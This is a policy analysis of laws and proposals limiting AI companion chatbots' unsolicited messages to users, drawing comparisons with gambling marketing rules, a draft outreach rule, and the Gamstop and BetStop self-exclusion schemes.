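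The duties apply only if the product is directed to minors or the company knows that the user is under 18. The law doesn't require companies to find out how old their users are, and it doesn't define "reasonable measures". A company that screens every message has probably complied even if it occasionally lets a prohibited one through. Relying on a line in the prompt would be harder to defend, because code can easily block a message to an account marked as a child's.

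Governor Bob Ferguson signed the bill on 24 March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Any violation will count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so both the attorney general and private individuals can sue. The law provides no statutory damages, as LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, points out, so individuals may have little reason to sue. Private claims under the act also require an injury to business or property, which a teenager who lost sleep talking to a chatbot usually hasn't suffered.

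### New York: from a defining trait to a banned feature

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. It protects users of all ages but does not limit how companions message users first. It refers to unprompted emotional questions only in its definition of an AI companion, which EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, summarises as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unsolicited emotion-based questions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. Because a product must have all three traits to be covered, a company could argue that the law does not apply to a chatbot that never asks such questions.

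Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves the earlier law in place. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to minors. Several bear directly on outreach:

- unprompted or unsolicited questions or content about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user
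- suggestions that the companion experiences human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user
- emotional appeals, whether or not the user prompted them
- use of information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session

The last of these could block messages that a user has requested. Suppose a 16-year-old asks an assistant on Monday to remind her to take her tablets on Tuesday evening. The reminder would use health information that is more than twelve hours old, and the law has no exception for messages the user asked for. It exempts some tools that provide technical help or improve efficiency, but only if they cannot respond on other topics, so a general assistant would not qualify.

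The opening words of the definition may create a loophole. A feature is unsafe if it produces the listed outputs "at any point during" an interaction between the companion and the user. A company could argue that a notification to someone who closed the app two days ago is not part of any interaction. The better reading is probably that the notification starts one, since otherwise the ban on unsolicited questions would not cover those sent to people who aren't using the app, which are the most clearly unsolicited. The attorney general could settle this by regulation.

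The law affects more people than its title suggests because it requires age checks. A company may provide the listed features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. A user's own statement of age counts only if she says she is under 18, so an adult can't get the features by ticking a box. As the law firm Fox Rothschild observes, this shifts the burden to companies, although the law defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. Companies must offer at least one method that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them, and they must delete the data afterwards. These safeguards reduce the loss of privacy, but adults must still go through an age check to receive a friendly message.

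The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The final version of the bill does not let individuals sue for punitive damages. An earlier version did, and the Business Council of New York State included this among its objections in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*.

Other critics say that the law is too vague. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) gives another example from the forum. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a sweet that contains peanuts, the chatbot may not be allowed to warn her based on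 what she said earlier. The memory rule would be easier to defend with an exception for safety.

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the vague wording also raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to chatbots. In May 2025, in an early ruling in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. If other courts treat chatbot output as speech, New York's rules will be vulnerable because they depend on what a message contains. American courts usually scrutinise such rules more strictly than rules about when or how often someone may send a message. A cap of one message a week would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on emotional questions.

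### California: notifications off by default

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to remind users they know are minors to take breaks, and lets people sue if they suffer an injury. It does not restrict messages to absent users. An earlier draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

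On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaces the rules on minors. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), addresses outreach mainly through a default setting. From 1 July 2027, companies that let children use a companion must turn off its push notifications for them, and only a parent can turn the notifications back on. If no parent has linked an account, they stay off.

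An auditor could test this default with a new phone and a child's account, without having to decide whether a message is manipulative. But the law doesn't define push notifications, and the ordinary meaning excludes email. So the emails that Character.AI sent to test accounts set up as children's would probably not have broken this rule.

A second set of duties requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent the companion from suggesting that a child "needs to return frequently", encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming to be capable of emotion. An email with the subject line "Jump back in" might not do any of these things.

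SB 1119 could also reduce outreach to adults. Companies must either give everyone the children's protections or determine users' ages, starting with the age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store. A company that protects everyone this way must keep push notifications off for each user until it actually knows the user is an adult.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Romantic and adult companion apps together earn less than that, so the exemption probably covers nearly every company that sells only companions, and the early audits would mostly examine large technology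 firms.

SB 1119 may also leave a gap in the duties companies owe to minors. It removes SB 243's duties toward known minors without setting a start date for the removal, which should therefore take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws. The replacement duties start six months later. In between, the requirement to remind minors to take breaks appears to lapse. Outreach is unaffected because SB 243 never limited it.

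### Rewards and general assistants in other states

Several other states restrict inducements more broadly. Tobey and colleagues report that most of the twelve laws require companies to protect minors from manipulative attempts to increase engagement, such as offering points or rewards. These rules could apply to the in-app currency that Replika, Linky and Paradot give out daily.

Colorado's law requires reasonable measures against responses that simulate emotional dependence. The state's attorney general has proposed rules for judging a company's efforts, based partly on whether it tested its safeguards, monitored the results and fixed the problems it found. Connecticut's law forbids offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions, so a company could break the law even if its companion has not yet sent a harmful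 message.

The states also differ on which products count as companions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026), California and Washington look at whether a system can sustain a human-like relationship, which may include tutors and general assistants. Oregon requires evidence of relational behaviour, such as memory and emotional engagement, so its law covers fewer products. A personal agent like OpenAI's Dots could therefore count as a companion in Washington but not in Oregon, depending on how it behaves. The Washington and Oregon laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

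### "How did the exam go?" under three laws

Suppose a 15-year-old tells her companion on Monday that she has an exam on Friday. On Friday evening, with the app closed, she gets a push notification: "I've been thinking about you, how did the exam go?" The company knows her age, and all the 2027 rules are in force.

In Washington, the outcome depends on whether the message prompts her to return for emotional support or companionship. The message is probably a prohibited prompt, even though it contains no request to come back, because she can answer only by opening the app and "I've been thinking about you" offers companionship. The company could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable measures to stop such messages. "How did the exam go?" on its own is less clearly prohibited, especially if the companion had been helping her revise.

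New York's law would almost certainly prohibit the full message. The first half implies a personal relationship and perhaps human feelings. The second half asks about an exam, not directly about an emotion, so the ban on emotional questions might not apply. But the companion knows about the exam only because she mentioned it on Monday, so if an exam is a matter "personal to the user", the question alone breaks the twelve-hour rule.

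In California, SB 1119 keeps a companion's notifications to a child off unless a parent turns them on. It also turns off memory of earlier conversations by default, so the companion shouldn't remember that the child had an exam. If a parent has enabled both, a notification asking "How did the exam go?" is probably lawful. Adding "I've been thinking about you" could still count as a claim to be conscious, which the company must take reasonable measures to prevent.

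If the user is 30, Washington's restriction doesn't apply, and neither does New York's once the company has checked her age. In California, she could receive the message unless the company doesn't know her age and has chosen to treat everyone as a child. None of the three laws would stop the companion from sending her the same message every evening, or after she had said she was trying to quit.

The 15-year-old might have welcomed the question. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, DC, argues in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) that states may over-regulate companions before the technology reaches its potential. Its examples of benefits include tutors that adapt to a student's pace and give support without judgement. When Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, AB 1064, he similarly said he wanted to protect children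 without measures that "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". An analysis by the California Legislature reproduces his veto message.

This objection is strongest against New York's memory rule, which blocks a follow-up question even if the child and her parents want it. It is weaker against California's default, which a parent can reverse. But the parent must link an account and look through the settings, and the children who would most value a check-in may be less likely to have a parent who does this.

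### Europe's dependency test and China's draft rules

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, and they may change it considerably before then.

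Under Article 14, providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the same duty would apply to general chatbots. By default, systems also could not reuse what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except for safety. That exception would allow the peanut warning, which New York's law may prohibit, but not the question about the exam.

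The dependency test suits a pattern of messages better than a single message. In Roeingh's example, a companion remembers that a child was lonely, tells her it missed her, and encourages her to come back when she feels misunderstood. Each message may look harmless, but over several months they could lead her to rely on the companion instead of other people.

It is much harder to show that a design is likely to create dependency. The proposal doesn't define the line between ordinary attachment and dependency, and the same companion may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Kirk and colleagues needed four weeks and thousands of adults to detect a modest difference in how sad people were to lose a chatbot. Providers would have to assess the risk before launch, when they have no long-term users to study. Roeingh notes that Article 14 does not expressly address training. A company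 could therefore still reward its system for return visits during training, unless someone could show that the result was likely to create dependency.

A separate provision would be easier to apply to outreach. It would bar social networks, video platforms and games from encouraging minors to use the chatbots they include. An Instagram notification inviting a 14-year-old to resume a chat with an AI character would seem to break that rule, whatever its tone. The rule would not cover standalone companion apps.

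China's internet regulator took a different approach in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services, which would protect adults as well as children. The draft would prohibit providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and companions would need an easy exit that providers could not obstruct. The exit rule concerns people leaving a conversation, so it would not clearly stop a companion from messaging them the next day. The final wording may differ from this consultation draft.

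### Deceptive messages and the Match Group case

Adults get more protection from general consumer law. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A message is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this rule to messages that drew people into a service when it sued Match Group in 2019. Free users of Match.com, the company's dating site, had to subscribe to read messages from other members. Match emailed them to say that someone was interested. According to the FTC's complaint, it sent these emails even when its systems had flagged that person as a likely scammer, although it held back flagged accounts' messages to paying subscribers until it had checked them. The FTC counted 499,691 subscriptions bought within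 24 hours of such an email between June 2016 and May 2018.

The case is a useful model but a limited precedent, because no court ruled on whether the emails were deceptive. In 2022 a federal court dismissed the claims about them under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. Match paid $14 million in 2025 to settle the remaining claims, which concerned a subscription guarantee, billing disputes and cancellation.

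Companion companies would probably find it harder to use Section 230, because their own systems write the messages. The clearest violations would be false statements of fact. For example, a notification might tell a user that her companion has written her a letter, when the program generates the letter only after she opens the app and pays. She would have acted on a false claim, much as the FTC said Match's customers did. Linky's notifications could raise a similar problem. They don't clearly distinguish human users from AI characters, so a user could be misled into returning because she thinks a real person wrote to her.

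"I miss you" is a harder case because the company can reply that it has told users they are talking to an AI, so no reasonable adult would take the words literally. But a message can influence someone who isn't deceived, as the Maoxiang user's account suggests.

The FTC could instead call the practice unfair. It would have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that users can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. The case would be strongest if a company kept messaging users who had asked it to stop and gave them no working way to block the messages. For ordinary outreach, the lack of evidence of harm would be a serious obstacle.

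States also have their own consumer laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press). Such cases can reach conduct that no companion law mentions, but they are slow, and a provider can't learn from them in advance how many messages it may send.

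### Choosing what the rule should measure

These texts differ most in what an investigator would have to prove.

| Text | Status on 5 December 2026 | Whom its outreach rules protect | What decides whether a message is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | In force | Nobody specifically | No limit on outreach |
| California SB 243 | In force | Nobody specifically | No limit on outreach |
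| Washington HB 2225 | Enacted, starts 1 January 2027 | Known minors and users of products directed to minors | Whether it prompts a return for support or companionship, and whether the company took reasonable measures |
| New York S9051B | Enacted, starts 1 January 2027 | Minors and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | What it contains and how old the information in it is |
| California SB 1119 | Enacted, outreach rules start 1 July 2027 | Children, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | Mainly whether a parent has turned notifications on |
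| EU KIDS Act | Proposal | Minors | Whether the design is likely to create emotional dependency |

A rule about purpose requires evidence of the company's intent. Such evidence sometimes exists, as in the guidelines for Meta's Project Omni, but a company that expected an investigation could describe the same messages as wellness check-ins. A rule about effects avoids arguments over motives but requires long studies. Enforcing New York's approach requires only a screenshot and the chat history, but it prohibits some kind and useful messages as well as manipulative ones. California's default is the easiest to check, but a company can get around it by using another channel.

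For children, the best starting point is California's default, extended to email and text messages. Washington's wording could then cover messages a parent has allowed, which have to be judged by their content. New York's twelve-hour limit on memory seems too blunt without exceptions for safety and for reminders the child has requested.

A default that only a parent can change makes no sense for adults, and a complete ban would take messages away from people who value them. An Illinois bill, SB 3262, suggests another option, which is to let adults opt in. If permission for all notifications counted as an opt-in, most companies could claim to have it already, including those that reward users for granting it. A meaningful opt-in would be a separate choice about messages from the companion, with no reward attached and a limit on how often they arrive. Someone might still agree while doing well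 and regret it during a difficult period, so users would also need a simple way to withdraw.

Bernstein argued in May 2026 for a public-health approach to companions, an alternative to rules about particular messages. Public-health regulation generally tries to reduce harm across a population, with measures such as age limits, warnings and product standards. It could address daily rewards, late-night sessions and outreach together, whereas a company barred from sending one kind of message can switch to another inducement. But strong measures need evidence about the whole population, and researchers have not yet measured even the effect of one companion message on one group of users. A regulator can require an opt-in and a weekly cap for outreach without that evidence, because both leave adults free to use the product as much as they like.

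## Limiting inducements as gambling rules do

Betting companies in Great Britain already have to get customers to opt in before sending them offers. The rules for these companies show how such a requirement works in practice and what the regulator gave up to bring it into force.

### Great Britain: consent by product and channel

The Gambling Commission licenses gambling companies in Great Britain. Since 1 May 2025 it has required online betting, casino and bingo companies to let customers choose which products they hear about and through which channels. *Direct marketing preferences* requires every option to start switched off. If a customer ticks only "betting" and "email", the company may email her a free bet on Saturday's football, but it may not text her the same offer or email her about casino games. The company may add a confirmation screen to let her accept or decline her choices,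 but not to encourage her to change them.

A more general rule, in the Gambling Commission's *Marketing*, requires companies to get customers' informed and specific consent before sending them direct electronic marketing. Companies must let customers withdraw that consent at every contact, and must be able to prove that customers gave it. A company that breaks either rule risks a fine, prosecution or the loss of its licence.

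The choice of channels covers phone calls, emails and texts, but not push notifications. The Gambling Commission had proposed including notifications but left them out because, according to its *Summer 2023 consultation*, people can already control them on their phones, and a second set of controls might conflict with the first. This gap may be tolerable for betting, but it would be serious for companions, which rely heavily on notifications.

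The Commission also softened its proposal that companies stop marketing to existing customers who had not updated their preferences, after operators objected that they would lose touch with people who log in only occasionally. The final rule lets companies rely on the old consent until the customer next logs in. Someone who stopped betting in 2024 may therefore still receive offers. She can unsubscribe, but she will see the new choices only if she goes back to the betting site. Some respondents had suggested that companies stop marketing to long-inactive customers, but the Commission did not adopt this.

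### Great Britain: what a bonus may require

New rules on the bonuses themselves took effect on 19 January 2026 (Duncalf, *Reminder*, 2026). The main one limits wagering requirements, which make customers bet a certain amount before they can withdraw bonus money. Some companies had required bets of 60 times the bonus, or £600 for a £10 bonus, according to the Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation* (2025). The limit is now ten times, or £100.

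Companies can still count stakes on some games at less than their full value. If each £1 staked on roulette counts as 30p, the customer has to stake about £333 to release the same £10. The Commission decided not to restrict these weightings for now.

Companies also may not combine different kinds of gambling in one offer, such as a sports bet that earns free casino spins. And they may not give customers a larger reward for qualifying sooner.

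The Commission was less successful with rewards for frequent gambling. Under the old code, a reward could not depend on gambling for a set length of time or with a set frequency. The Commission proposed replacing this rule with a duty to avoid incentives that lead to "excessive intensity" of gambling. It dropped the proposed duty because the term was too hard to define, but deleted the old rule anyway. The Commission's guide for operators, *Socially responsible incentives* (Rajania, 2025), confirms that a company may offer a free daily game to customers who log on to its app, as long as any gambling prizes are all of one kind. The British rules would therefore probably allow rewards like the daily coins that some companion apps give out.

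It is too early to say whether the British rules have reduced harm. In February 2026, the National Centre for Social Research was still evaluating part of the wider gambling reforms (Sutcliffe, *Evaluation update*, 2026). In May, a minister told Parliament that the findings would appear later that year (Parallel Parliament, *Gambling*, 2026).

### Sweden and Australia

Sweden lets gambling companies offer a bonus only the first time a customer plays. Some lotteries that raise money for good causes are exempt. The current *Gambling Act* (2018), translated by the gambling authority Spelinspektionen, defines a bonus as a discount or similar financial incentive directly linked to the gambling. After a customer closes an account, the company may market to them directly only if they agreed to this while closing it. Penalties can reach 10% of the company's annual sales from licensed gambling.

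According to the Australian Government's *Strongest ever gambling reforms passed* (2026), Australia's new law will ban betting companies from sending inducements directly to people in their first 14 days as customers, customers the company has identified as at risk, and people who left the national self-exclusion register in the past three months. The law received Royal Assent on 26 August 2026, but the Australian Government's *Gambling reforms 2026* (2026) says that the limits on inducements will start only once preparatory work is complete. *Inducements are at the centre of the government's long‑awaited gambling reform* (2026) reports that a parliamentary inquiry had recommended a complete ban on online gambling inducements.

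The Australian law also bans staff, agents and third parties from earning commissions based on a customer's gambling, as the law firm Senet explains in *Australia's gambling advertising reforms* (2026). This resembles a ban on training a companion's outreach using data on whether recipients came back. Both rules remove the incentive to put more pressure on the people who respond most.

Companies usually try to win back ordinary customers with free bets, and of the three systems, only Sweden's forbids this. Suppose a customer has not placed a bet for a month and shows no sign of a gambling problem. A British company may email her a free bet if she has opted in. A Swedish company may write to her in moderate terms but may not offer the free bet, because she has played before. Once the Australian limits start, a company there may still send her the offer unless she has recently left the self-exclusion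 register.

### Does direct marketing make people gamble more?

The best evidence comes from an Australian experiment, *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 the researchers recruited regular sports and race bettors who said they were willing to stop receiving marketing from every betting company they used. They randomly chose some bettors to opt out and send proof, such as a screenshot, while the others carried on as usual. Both groups then answered a survey every two days for two weeks.

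| Reported result | Marketing as usual (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | 23% fewer |
| Amount bet over two weeks (Australian dollars) | 185.50 | 113.40 | 39% less |
| Harms per survey, out of ten | 0.77 | 0.25 | 67% fewer |

The harms included feeling distressed about betting. Both groups bet most at weekends, but the people who had opted out bet less on those days. The gap in the number of bets narrowed over the two weeks, but the gaps in spending and harm did not clearly narrow.

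These are large effects, but the trial has a serious weakness. Of the roughly 250 people told to opt out, 151 did not send the required proof, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The control group had no such task and lost at most 22 people. Those who went to every betting company's website and collected screenshots may have been more organised or keener to cut down, and might have bet less even if the marketing had continued. The two groups had similar rates of gambling problems at the start, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out. Comparing everyone assigned to each group would have avoided the problem.

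The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and they relied on participants' own reports of their betting. Participants also knew whether they had opted out, which may itself have encouraged them to take a break. The true effect is probably smaller than the table suggests, but it is unlikely to be zero.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *The association between gambling marketing and unplanned gambling spend* (Wardle, Critchlow and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of British sports bettors, including most of those with gambling problems, said marketing had prompted them to spend money they hadn't planned to. *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?*, a systematic review, includes an Australian diary study that linked direct messages to betting. Such links are hard to interpret because companies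 may send more messages to people who already bet heavily.

Even a perfect gambling trial would be weak evidence of how strongly a companion's messages affect users. The bettors were active customers who typically bet at least once a fortnight, not people who had stopped betting. They also stopped receiving both the offers and the contact, so the effect of a message without a financial offer is unknown.

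### How companies adapt

Swedish companies tried to avoid the limit on bonuses by calling them something else. Snabbare offered customers "cash gifts" and free spins, and the gambling authority fined it SEK 65 million, about €6 million. ComeOn Sweden argued that its cash gifts had no direct link to its games. SBC News' *Swedish Administrative Court upholds penalties against operators* (2022) reports that a court upheld penalties in these cases. NGG Nordic had offered weekly surprises, raffles and rewards for loyal players. SBC News' *NGG Nordic and SkillOnNet appeals on bonus ban violations rejected* (2022) puts its penalty at SEK 14 million. Kindred described its offers as more of an in-game mechanic than a bonus, according to Affiverse's *Spelinspektionen orders Kindred Group to pay 100 million SEK for bonus violations*.

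The regulator had partly invited these arguments. In its decision against ComeOn, Spelinspektionen (2021) recalls telling the industry in 2019 that it would not define "bonus" exhaustively. Companies would have to interpret the law themselves, and the regulator's decisions would establish the meaning over time. This let the regulator apply the rule to new kinds of offer, but companies found out that an offer broke the rule only after they had made it.

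After a 2020 Spanish decree restricted gambling advertising, sponsorship and welcome bonuses, companies shifted spending from sponsorship to affiliates, the websites and promoters that send them customers. Spending on sponsorship fell from €26.8 million in 2020 to €3.1 million in 2022, while spending on affiliates was 46% higher in 2024 than in 2020, SBC News (2025) reports. New accounts fell in each of the three years after the restrictions. But customers' deposits rose from €2.19 billion in 2020 to €3.18 billion in 2023, according to Focus Gaming News' *Spanish gambling signups halved after marketing restrictions*. This rise doesn't show that the decree failed, because deposits might have risen even faster without it. But a limit aimed mainly at how companies attract new customers may do little for existing ones.

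In April 2024 Spain's Supreme Court struck down several of the restrictions, including the one on welcome bonuses. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs reports that the number of active players rose by 21.63% that year and links the rise to the return of the bonuses, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the bonuses caused it.

An Australian parliamentary inquiry heard that marketing "naturally flows to the unregulated gaps" (quoted in Medianet, 2024). For AI companions, the obvious gaps are email, new characters and messages disguised as account notices.

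### Are companions similar enough to gambling?

The comparison with gambling fits companion apps that earn money from each visit better than those that charge a flat subscription. A subscriber who chats for six hours a day pays the same as one who chats for ten minutes, and costs the company more in computing. The company wants subscribers to stay, but it doesn't profit from each extra hour of chat as a bookmaker profits, on average, from each extra bet.

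Companions' messages most resemble gambling offers in their timing. In interviews that Rockloff and colleagues review, gamblers found direct offers appealing while they were gambling, but aggressive and harmful when they were trying to cut down. A companion's message to someone who has gone quiet could be just as badly timed.

Gamblers lose money, while companion users mostly lose time or become more attached than they want to be. The Gambling Commission could limit required betting to ten times the bonus because bonuses and bets are both sums of money. No regulator can set a similar limit on affection. It can limit the number of messages, but it has to choose that number without knowing how much harm each message does.

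A regulator also cannot assume that a return visit is bad for a companion user. The odds favour the bookmaker, so a message that prompts an extra bet costs the average customer money, even if she enjoys placing it. A message that prompts a conversation with a companion may cheer the user up at no cost. This is a good reason not to copy Sweden's near-total ban on repeat offers.

A betting company can also stop sending offers without changing the bets it sells, whereas a companion's messages are part of the product. Someone who pays for a companion that messages her during the day would get a worse service if it could only reply. The wording of a "thinking of you" message doesn't show whether the company sent it to please her or to bring her back, and it was probably meant to do both. A rule that applied only to "marketing" would therefore lead to repeated disputes about which messages count.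 It is better to regulate all messages that the companion sends first and exempt those the user has asked for.

Gambling companies need a licence, so their regulators also have a sanction that companion regulators lack. The British rules on consent and proof still suit companions well, because they don't depend on money or on a finding that the service is harmful. The case for banning particular messages is weaker than the case for these rules.

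### A draft rule for companions

The draft below is for adults. Children would keep the stricter default under which only a parent can turn the messages on.

1. A company may send unsolicited outreach only through channels the user has switched on. Each channel has its own switch, and every switch starts off.
2. A company may not give users any benefit for switching on messages, or for opening the app on a particular day or after an absence.
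3. Outreach may not state or imply that the companion is suffering, lonely or in need of the user.
4. A company may send a user at most one outreach message in any seven days, counting all its characters, apps and channels together.
5. After sending one, it may not send another until the user has written to the companion.

A message the user has specifically requested, such as a reminder, is not outreach and does not count toward the limits.

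#### Separate consent for each channel

An opt-in lets users who enjoy the messages choose to receive them. It has to cover push notifications, which the British rule does not. A phone's own controls are not enough, because a user can only turn off all of an app's notifications together unless the developer has divided them into categories. Otherwise, she would have to give up billing alerts to stop the companion's notifications.

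The easiest way for a company to get around the rule is to keep asking users for permission. Respondents to the British consultation expected betting companies to pester customers who didn't reply and steer them toward certain choices. A companion could do this far more effectively by asking during an intimate conversation whether it may text the user tomorrow. Companies should therefore ask only on a plain settings screen, and their companions should not raise the subject.

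An auditor could test the default by opening an account, leaving every switch off and waiting. Any outreach would be a breach. The auditor could also check the transcripts for a character asking for permission. For real users, the company should have to produce a dated record of consent, as British betting companies must, so that a missing record counts against the company.

#### No rewards for returning

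Consent to receive messages means little if a company rewards users for giving it, as two of the apps that Rauh and colleagues examined do with in-app currency. Daily rewards can also bring people back without any message, so a company that had to send fewer messages might make the rewards bigger.

The Swedish cases suggest that companies would rename the reward. They could call coins a present from the character, or replace them with a "relationship level" that falls when the user stays away. A definition limited to financial incentives would not cover the relationship level. The draft therefore covers any benefit that depends on notifications or on when someone opens the app, and it should treat avoiding a loss as a benefit.

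An auditor could easily test this part by opening two identical accounts, using one every day and the other once a month, and comparing what each had received by the end. A third account that refused notifications would show whether the company rewarded people for accepting them.

Limiting daily rewards would mainly hurt users who don't pay, since some of them rely on daily coins to use better features. A company could avoid this by giving them the same number of coins each month whether or not they opened the app, though it would lose the daily visits.

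#### No claims of suffering or need

A message saying that a companion is lonely puts pressure on the user without telling her anything useful. Banning such claims from messages the companion sends first would still allow a friendly greeting. The ban should not cover conversations the user starts, because some people choose to talk to a melodramatic character.

Companies could evade this rule by hinting at loneliness, with a message such as "The flat is very quiet tonight." They could also switch from guilt to curiosity, as in "I've worked out something about you." The rule might then push companies toward the technique that kept people in the conversation longest in the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

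A breach would be visible in the text of the message, but people would disagree about which hints counted. The Gambling Commission gave up on "excessive intensity" because it couldn't define the term, and "manipulative" would be no easier to define. A short list of forbidden claims (that the companion is lonely, hurt, afraid or waiting) would catch fewer messages but be much easier to enforce. This part is also the most exposed to a free speech challenge in the United States, because it restricts what a message says. It is the weakest of the five parts, and a regulator could drop it without weakening the others.

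#### At most one message a week

A cap on how often a companion messages users first works even if people disagree about whether a message is manipulative. Rockloff and colleagues list frequency caps among the policies that would reduce exposure to gambling marketing while preserving choice. No study shows that one message a week is the right limit for companions, but it is a cautious starting point that a regulator should revise once companies have run proper trials.

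A company might try to get around the cap by sending messages from more characters, so the draft counts messages from all of a user's characters together. The company might also label outreach as an account notice ("Your weekly memory summary is ready"), so the cap should cover any notice that invites the user to resume a conversation, whoever appears to have sent it.

Companies could also exploit the exemption for requested messages. If a company invited everyone to "request" a daily good-morning text during sign-up, the cap would apply to almost nobody. A request should count only if the user chose the subject and schedule herself, and it should lapse after a few months unless she renews it. People who want a daily greeting could still have one.

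An auditor can check the cap by having a test account reply to each message and counting how many arrive. An account that never replies would not test the cap properly, because the fifth rule should already have stopped the companion from sending messages. The auditor could use the company's delivery logs to check whether the cap holds for people who use many characters or several of the company's apps.

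#### Silence after one unanswered message

With only a weekly cap, a person who never replied could receive 52 messages a year, but under the fifth rule she would receive one. She could refuse further messages by ignoring the first, without having to find a setting or explain herself to the companion. Meta's Project Omni included a similar stop, so a large company has already thought it practical.

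The rule's effect depends on what counts as an answer. If opening the app counted, a user who opened it to turn off the messages would become eligible for another. The draft requires her to write to the companion, but a company could add a button to the notification that sends a wave with one tap, and some people would press it by accident. One-tap reactions should not count. A reply asking the companion to stop should not count either, and it should switch the messages off.

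A single idle account can reveal a breach. If a user receives two messages without writing anything in between, the company has broken the rule, whatever the messages say. The company could more easily defend the second message if its marketing team sent it as an email, so the rule should also cover marketing emails that invite an absent user back.

A drawback of the rule is that someone too depressed to answer the first message won't get a second, even though it might help her. She could request regular check-ins while she is well, but not everyone will foresee the need. A second message might reach her, but it would also go to everyone who had ignored the first on purpose.

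## Letting users exclude themselves

Weekly caps and opt-in requirements limit how hard a company can press its users, but they do little for people who keep opening the app on their own and wish they didn't. Self-exclusion is meant to help these users by obliging the company to turn them away for a period they choose. Great Britain has had a national self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, Gamstop, since 2018, and Australia launched its own, BetStop, in August 2023.

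### From the request to the return

Someone in Britain who wants to stop gambling online gives Gamstop her details and chooses a minimum exclusion period of six months, one year or five years. Gamstop then verifies her identity, which takes a few minutes according to its *History*. The Gambling Commission's *3.5.3*, a binding part of its code for online operators, requires them to refuse her service, close her accounts, return any money in them and point her to counselling. They have two days to take her off their marketing lists or mark her as someone they may not contact.

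Coming back is deliberately slower than leaving. Gamstop won't lift an exclusion early. *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?* explains that when the minimum period ends, the exclusion stays in place for another seven years unless the user requests a code from their account and phones to remove it. They then have at least 24 hours to change their mind. Gamstop's *How will I know when my exclusion period has expired?* confirms that the scheme doesn't contact people when the period ends, so it doesn't remind them that they could gamble again. Under the Gambling Commission's *3.5.4*, companies should also send them no marketing until they have asked for it or agreed to it. That provision sets out good practice, and a company can't be fined for departing from it.

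BetStop lets people exclude themselves from licensed online and phone betting for anything from three months to a lifetime. A person may name up to five support persons, whom the scheme alerts if the person tries to leave early. Eccles (2025), in *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop*, explains that people can cancel early after three months if they discuss the decision with a counsellor, psychologist or doctor, sign a declaration that they have done so, and wait seven days. About 2% of users have cancelled early. The Australian Government's *Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026* (2026), as drafted in May, would also require them to confirm the decision after the seven days, or the exclusion would continue. Parliament has since passed the reforms, most of which start on 1 January 2027.

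| | Gamstop | BetStop |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest period | Six months | Three months |
| Longest period | Five years | Lifetime |
| Leaving early | Not possible | Possible after three months |
| When the period ends | Exclusion continues for up to seven years unless the person phones | Exclusion ends |
| People excluded in mid-2026 | 614,738 | 40,160 |

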